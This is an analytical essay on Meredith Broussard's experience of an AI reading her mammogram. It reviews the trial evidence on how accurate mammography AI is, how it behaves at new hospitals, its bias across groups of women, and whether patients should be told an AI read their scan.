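Broussard had expected the program to study her whole medical record and then announce a result. At her 2024 lecture, according to Zaringhalam, she compared this to the balloons that appear when someone texts "congratulations". Instead, the program gave her only a circle and a score, she said in The Markup's interview *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer* (2023). If an AI researcher could be this wrong about what a program does, most patients probably are too. Her trouble with the downloads also matters because patients without usable copies of their scans can't easily have anyone else check them.

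The program never had a valid image to read in the failed first run, so the result should not count as a missed cancer. Besides the two faults that Broussard and Robinson found, the screenshots had probably lost most of their shades of grey. The original mammograms can have 4,096 shades, while an ordinary screen image has 256.

Geras and colleagues had tested how resolution affected their earlier program. Halving the height and width of the images lowered its average AUC from 0.733 to 0.722, and reducing them to an eighth lowered it to 0.678. They had trained a new network for each image size. Broussard gave small images to a network trained only on large ones, which probably reduces accuracy more.

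The first run should worry hospitals because the program returned a reassuring result when it should have rejected the files. Hospitals don't normally run their software on screenshots, but a product for patients should check its input.

The successful second run is very weak evidence of the program's accuracy. A program that finds half of all cancers would have an even chance of finding hers, and the surgeon said hers was an easy one. In the NYU data, radiologists could not see the biopsied spot on the mammogram in about a third of the exams with a biopsy, even when they knew where to look. Broussard also ran no mammograms of healthy breasts, so she learned nothing about false alarms. She could not test for bias because she had no groups of patients to compare.

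Broussard writes that she found in her own inquiry that machine learning models do well in the lab and much worse outside it. Her experiment doesn't support this, because the program worked once it had the right files. Any support for her claim has to come from studies of other hospitals' patients.

### Prediction, diagnosis and instinct

Broussard argues that a computer generates a prediction, while a doctor makes a diagnosis. The program calculates how closely parts of an image resemble areas that people marked as cancer in the training data. A doctor can look at several kinds of scan, read the patient's history and talk to her before reaching a conclusion. This is a fair account of the information each has. The NYU program had no information about Broussard's family, although cancer had killed her mother and several other relatives.

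But Broussard is comparing one step with the whole process. A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram doesn't diagnose cancer either. Her radiologist pointed to an area of concern and sent her for an ultrasound, which is much like drawing a red box. The diagnosis came after more tests.

Broussard is less convincing when she attributes her doctor's ability to spot cancer partly to the survival instinct, which a computer lacks. She has that instinct too, but she saw only blobs. Her doctor could see the cancer because of years of training and practice. A student made a similar objection in Grinnell College's *CSC 395 Fall 2023* (2023), a page of responses to the chapter, pointing out that people and computers both need training to recognise cancer.

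Even trained readers often disagree. Geras and colleagues asked four experienced doctors to sort the same 500 exams into the three report categories. Agreement between pairs of doctors ranged from 0.29 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Broussard is probably right that programs and doctors read scans differently. When Wu and colleagues averaged their readings, the result was better than either alone. This suggests that they make somewhat different mistakes, which is a reason to use both. Her better objection is about care, and a more accurate program would not answer it. She told MIT Technology Review that she doesn't want a "sterile, computational future" in which a woman has a mammogram and a little red box tells her she probably has cancer.

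### Should the hospital have told her?

Nobody told Broussard before her mammogram that an AI would read it. She found out only because she read her entire record, and even then she couldn't learn what the AI had found.

Lee Rodriguez makes the legal case for telling patients about AI's role in their care in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the Michigan Law Review. Under the standard from the American case *Canterbury v. Spence*, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know before accepting or refusing care. Courts already treat who provides that care as relevant, for example when a hospital substitutes another surgeon, lets a trainee take part or sends a scan elsewhere for reading. Rodriguez thinks the same reasoning covers AI once it plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. The proposed rule would require the hospital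 to acknowledge the AI's role, but not to explain how the AI works, let the patient veto it or offer a human-only alternative.

Rodriguez opens with an imaginary patient who learns weeks later that an algorithm ruled out cancer on her MRI, and writes that current law would not have required anyone to tell her. That is no longer true in Texas, where a 2025 law, Senate Bill 1188, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose it to their patients.

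Disclosure may also have the practical benefit of preserving patients' trust. Broussard quotes Justin Sanders, a palliative care physician in Boston, who expected patients to find out about these tools and feared that this could undermine their trust in ways that were probably avoidable. Her own reaction to the note suggests that he was right. A sentence about the AI when she booked the scan, and the program's name and result in her report, would have taken little effort and answered most of her questions.

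A separate consent form is harder to justify. Broussard herself points out that few people read the forms they already sign, and hospitals don't ask permission for every other piece of software used in a scan. In the arrangement she describes, the doctor enters a reading before seeing the AI's result, so a patient who refused the AI would get the same first reading and lose only a second check. The case for asking consent would be much stronger if a hospital let an AI decide which scans a doctor reads.

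Patients may also want a say in whether developers can use their scans to build these programs. Broussard told Marketplace that developers work with images "that people have consented to". But for the NYU program, Wu and colleagues report a waiver of informed consent, which let them use the mammograms of 141,473 patients without asking them. A notice that an AI will read a woman's scan would not tell her that developers may also use it to build such a program.

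## How well does AI read mammograms, and for whom?

Broussard's own scans couldn't show how accurate a program was, but researchers have now tested mammogram AI on well over a million screening exams. Their results are relevant to several of her claims. In her 2023 book she wrote that machine learning models tend to do well in the lab and "deteriorate dramatically" outside it, and that AI was unlikely to replace physicians soon. In July 2024 she said on the podcast *Bias in Healthcare AI* that most programs looked only at static images and that breast cancer doctors mostly ignored the results. She also said she wouldn't pay an extra $40 for the AI reading that some patients were being offered.

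The screening trials have gone better than those remarks suggest. But she was right that a program can go wrong when it moves to a new hospital, and there is still little good evidence on how well these programs work for Black women.

### The record before her book

American clinics have used software to mark suspicious spots on mammograms since the late 1990s. The older software, called computer-aided detection, relied largely on features engineers had chosen in advance. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinics which adopted it recalled more healthy women and did more biopsies, without clearly finding more cancers. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 American mammograms read with and without it, and found no gain in accuracy.

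Machine learning programs looked more promising, but mostly in small tests. Karoline Freeman and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the *BMJ* in 2021 and found that in the large studies, 34 of 36 programs were less accurate than a single radiologist. Nobody had yet measured a program's accuracy in live screening, so Broussard had good reason to be sceptical when she wrote her book.

Her claim about the lab is about external validation, which means testing a model on patients from hospitals that did not supply its training data. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, puts the average AUC of programs working alone at about 0.89. But the range it predicts for a new setting runs from 0.73, which few hospitals would want, to 0.96, which is excellent. Neither the year nor the design of the studies explained the spread,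 so a hospital can't tell from the average how well a program will perform there.

### What happened in live screening

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. AI therefore replaced the second radiologist for most women, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

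*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear mammogram.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
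|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In ordinary screening, radiologists using AI did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms.

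*A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) describes a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers, but the difference could easily be chance, because the data fit anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20 percent, and they narrowly did.

The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which turn up between screening rounds. The rates in the table work out at about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. So AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers may be ones that the next mammogram would have caught, in which case the women gained an earlier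 diagnosis. Some may be cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. It is reassuring that 53 of the extra cancers were invasive, but only longer follow-up can show how many of the women benefited.

Germany's PRAIM study was larger but had a weaker design. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every scan. The AI tagged scans that looked normal and alerted radiologists if they cleared a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

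With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and without it 5.7. But the radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the program, and the AI group ended up with more scans that looked normal. The unadjusted figures were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the statistical correction for this imbalance. The correction is reasonable, and the result held up when the researchers tried other methods, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed it.

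More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk duct and in some women never will. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small enough to be due to chance.

Other studies have been less favourable. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens. On average, screening with AI found almost exactly as many cancers as standard double reading and led to as many recalls. That would still be useful to a programme short of radiologists if AI reduces the number of readings they have to do.

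Broussard's prediction about replacing physicians has held up in these programmes, though AI removed much of their work in MASAI. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 57 percent of scans that the program tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 17 percent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 percent lower. But radiologists in the AI group had found 20 cancers among those scans, and those 20 women would have wrongly received a clear result.

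### False alarms and the move to a new hospital

Even an accurate program raises many false alarms, because so few of the women screened have cancer. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, using a program with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. The program flags 48 of the cancers and misses 12. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,940 healthy women, which is 497 false alarms. Of the 545 women it flags, 91 percent are healthy.

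At MASAI's specificity of 98.5 percent, there would be about 149 false alarms. But that specificity measures the decisions radiologists made after seeing the AI's results. The AI's flags alone would have been a poor basis for recalling women.

The false alarm rate can also change when a program is used in a new place. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), many of whom worked for Google, tested a Google program in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They used scans of 115,973 women from 2015 and 2016. The program found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.5 for the first human reader, and flagged 6.5 percent of women, compared with 5.5 percent.

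The researchers then ran the program at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. Using a threshold based on the older scans, it flagged 11.3 percent of women at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other. The human first readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the program's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent, still above the human rates.

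This partly bears out Broussard's warning. The program told cancers from healthy breasts as well on the new scans as on the old, with an AUC of 0.98 on both. But its scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer suited them. Newer equipment may be part of the reason, because even in the older data the program flagged 10.9 percent of scans from one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3 percent from its predecessor. A hospital can correct a bad threshold quickly if somebody is checking. A hospital that kept the original setting would have sent two to three times as many scans for a further look as its human readers did.

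Software updates can also change how well the AI performs. In Norway, researchers compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the figure stayed at about 45 percent.

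American results are less certain, partly because most American mammograms have only one human reader. At the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Sarah Eskreis-Winkler presented a test of the AI program Transpara at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital. The vendor's benchmark was to rate more than 90 percent of known cancers as elevated risk. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) reports that the program rated 73 percent as high risk and 19 percent as intermediate, so it met the benchmark only if "intermediate" counts as elevated. For about a fifth of the cancers, it gave a low score or marked the wrong place. Many of the hospital's patients had already had breast cancer, and surgery can change how a breast looks on a scan. A typical clinic might get better results, but Memorial Sloan Kettering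 had to test the program to learn how well it worked on its own patients.

### Do radiologists ignore it?

Broussard based this claim on a paper she didn't name. She said the breast cancer doctors in the paper mostly ignored the AI because they found it unhelpful, while the lung cancer doctors liked having it confirm what they thought.

The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm supports Broussard's account of how doctors respond to AI results. Two radiologists read the mammograms of about 55,000 women, and a program from the company Lunit read them independently. Doctors recalled 4.6 percent of the women whose scans only the AI flagged, compared with 14.2 percent of those whose scans only one radiologist flagged, according to Iversen (2025), in *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases*.

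But of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone, 22 percent had cancer, compared with 3.4 percent of those recalled on one radiologist's flag. The rate was presumably lower among the women whom the AI flagged but doctors didn't recall, since doctors would have picked the most worrying scans. Still, the results suggest that doctors were sometimes too quick to dismiss the AI's flags.

German radiologists were more receptive. In PRAIM the alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged a scan clear, so accepting it meant changing their mind. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the women whose alerts they accepted turned out to have cancer. How much attention doctors pay to AI seems to depend a lot on how and when they see its results.

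### Is a $40 reading worth buying?

The largest set of American data on paid AI readings comes from RadNet, a chain of imaging centres that sells them. At RSNA in 2024, researchers from its AI subsidiary, DeepHealth, reported on 747,604 women, 36 percent of whom had paid for the AI programme. Doctors found cancer 43 percent more often in the women who paid. The researchers credited only about half of this increase to the AI, because women at higher risk were more likely to buy it. RadNet has a financial interest in the result, and the women were not randomly assigned to the programme.

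If a $40 AI reading found one more cancer per 1,000 women, as AI did in Germany, each extra cancer found would cost $40,000. Each woman would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of benefiting, and some chance of a false alarm. Broussard's decision not to buy a reading is therefore sensible enough, though her reason, that the technology isn't very advanced, is weaker than it was. A better objection is that if AI readings do help, charging for them excludes women who can't afford them.

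The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise an AI device without a study of its effect on patients' health. Most clearances require only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In August 2026 a team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a review of 1,357 authorised AI devices in *PLOS Digital Health*. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Of the 1,059 devices used in radiology, three had a registered prospective trial.

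That figure is damning for the industry as a whole, but the test is hard for a screening program to meet, because showing that a change in screening reduces deaths takes many years and a very large number of women. MASAI did not show a reduction in deaths either, and interval cancers are a reasonable measure in the meantime.

### More than one static image

All the trials above tested programs that score mammograms. Doctors still had to consider a woman's symptoms and family history, so the difference Broussard describes between a program and a doctor remains.

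However, researchers have begun to use more than one scan. Imaging Technology News' *Researchers* (2026) describes a study that followed women's AI risk scores over successive mammograms. The scores changed differently in women who developed cancer than in women who didn't, and a single exam can't show those changes.

AI can also help decide who needs a different kind of scan. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, published in December 2026, AI picked out women who had clear mammograms but a high risk of cancer. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who then had an MRI. The MRI detected the cancers, but few health systems could give one to everybody, so choosing the right women matters.

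### Who benefits?

On the podcast, Broussard described a study of a breast cancer model that was very accurate until the researchers "added in data on the patients' race", and then became very inaccurate for certain groups. She didn't name the study, so listeners can't check it. It's also unclear whether the researchers gave the model data on race or only separated its results by race, which would be very different experiments.

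Her worry is reasonable even without that study. Judy Gichoya and colleagues' research on inferring race from scans, which Simonite had reported on earlier, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022. Their models could infer race from mammograms with an AUC of 0.81, less reliably than from chest X-rays.

The most direct support for Broussard comes from a 2024 paper in *Radiology* by Derek Nguyen and colleagues at Duke University. They ran a commercial program on the mammograms of 4,855 women without cancer, from four racial and ethnic groups of fairly similar size. The odds of a false alarm were about 1.5 times as high for Black women as for white women, and about 0.7 times as high for Asian women. Women in their seventies also had more false alarms than women in their fifties. Because none of the women had cancer, the study can't show whether the program missed more cancers in any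 group.

The NHS study did include cancers, and Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences by ethnicity, age, deprivation or breast density when they compared the program with the first human reader. One exception was women of mixed ethnicity, for whom the program's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower. The study included only 1,132 of these women, about 20 of whom would have had cancer at the study's overall rate, so one woman's result could account for the gap. The program also tended to score Asian women somewhat too high, although mostly at thresholds the researchers didn't use.

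A much smaller American study, *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, found no significant difference by race, age or breast density, but with only 202 patients it could easily have missed an important one.

MASAI can't show whether AI reads mammograms equally well for women of different races and ethnicities, because the researchers did not include those data. Companies have often published very little demographic information too. Allegretto reports in *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?* that only 4 percent of the 151 imaging algorithms cleared in the United States between 2008 and 2021 came with demographic details of the people in their studies.

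The evidence on age and breast density is better. Dense breasts have more glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with AI across age groups and levels of density. In PRAIM, AI raised detection by 19 percent in dense breasts and 17 percent in others. The gain was 23 percent for women in their sixties and 12 percent for women in their fifties, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

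Broussard calls it a "total myth" that Black women have dense breasts. She said on the podcast that a doctor in Tennessee had been surprised to find dense breasts in a friend of hers who wasn't Black. The doctor was wrong to be surprised. In 2023 Karla Kerlikowske and colleagues reported that 37 percent of Black women in American screening records had dense breasts, compared with about 45 percent of white women and 66 percent of Asian women.

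After adjusting for age, menopause and body mass index, Kerlikowske and colleagues found that dense breasts were slightly more common in Black women than average, so Broussard goes too far when she says that Black women's breasts are no different from anybody else's. Only about a third of the women in PRAIM, who were 50 to 69, had dense breasts, so it is also wrong to say that most breasts are dense at every age. But a doctor can see a woman's breast density on her mammogram and doesn't need to guess it from her race.

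A British trial called EDITH, launched in November 2026, may provide better answers. It will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). About 30 screening centres will compare standard double reading with two uses of AI, as a replacement for the second reader and as a way to decide whether a scan needs one human reader or two. According to the trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the researchers will compare programs from several companies and report results by age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status. They will publish cancer detection and recall rates first. Results on interval cancers will take longer because British women wait three years between mammograms.
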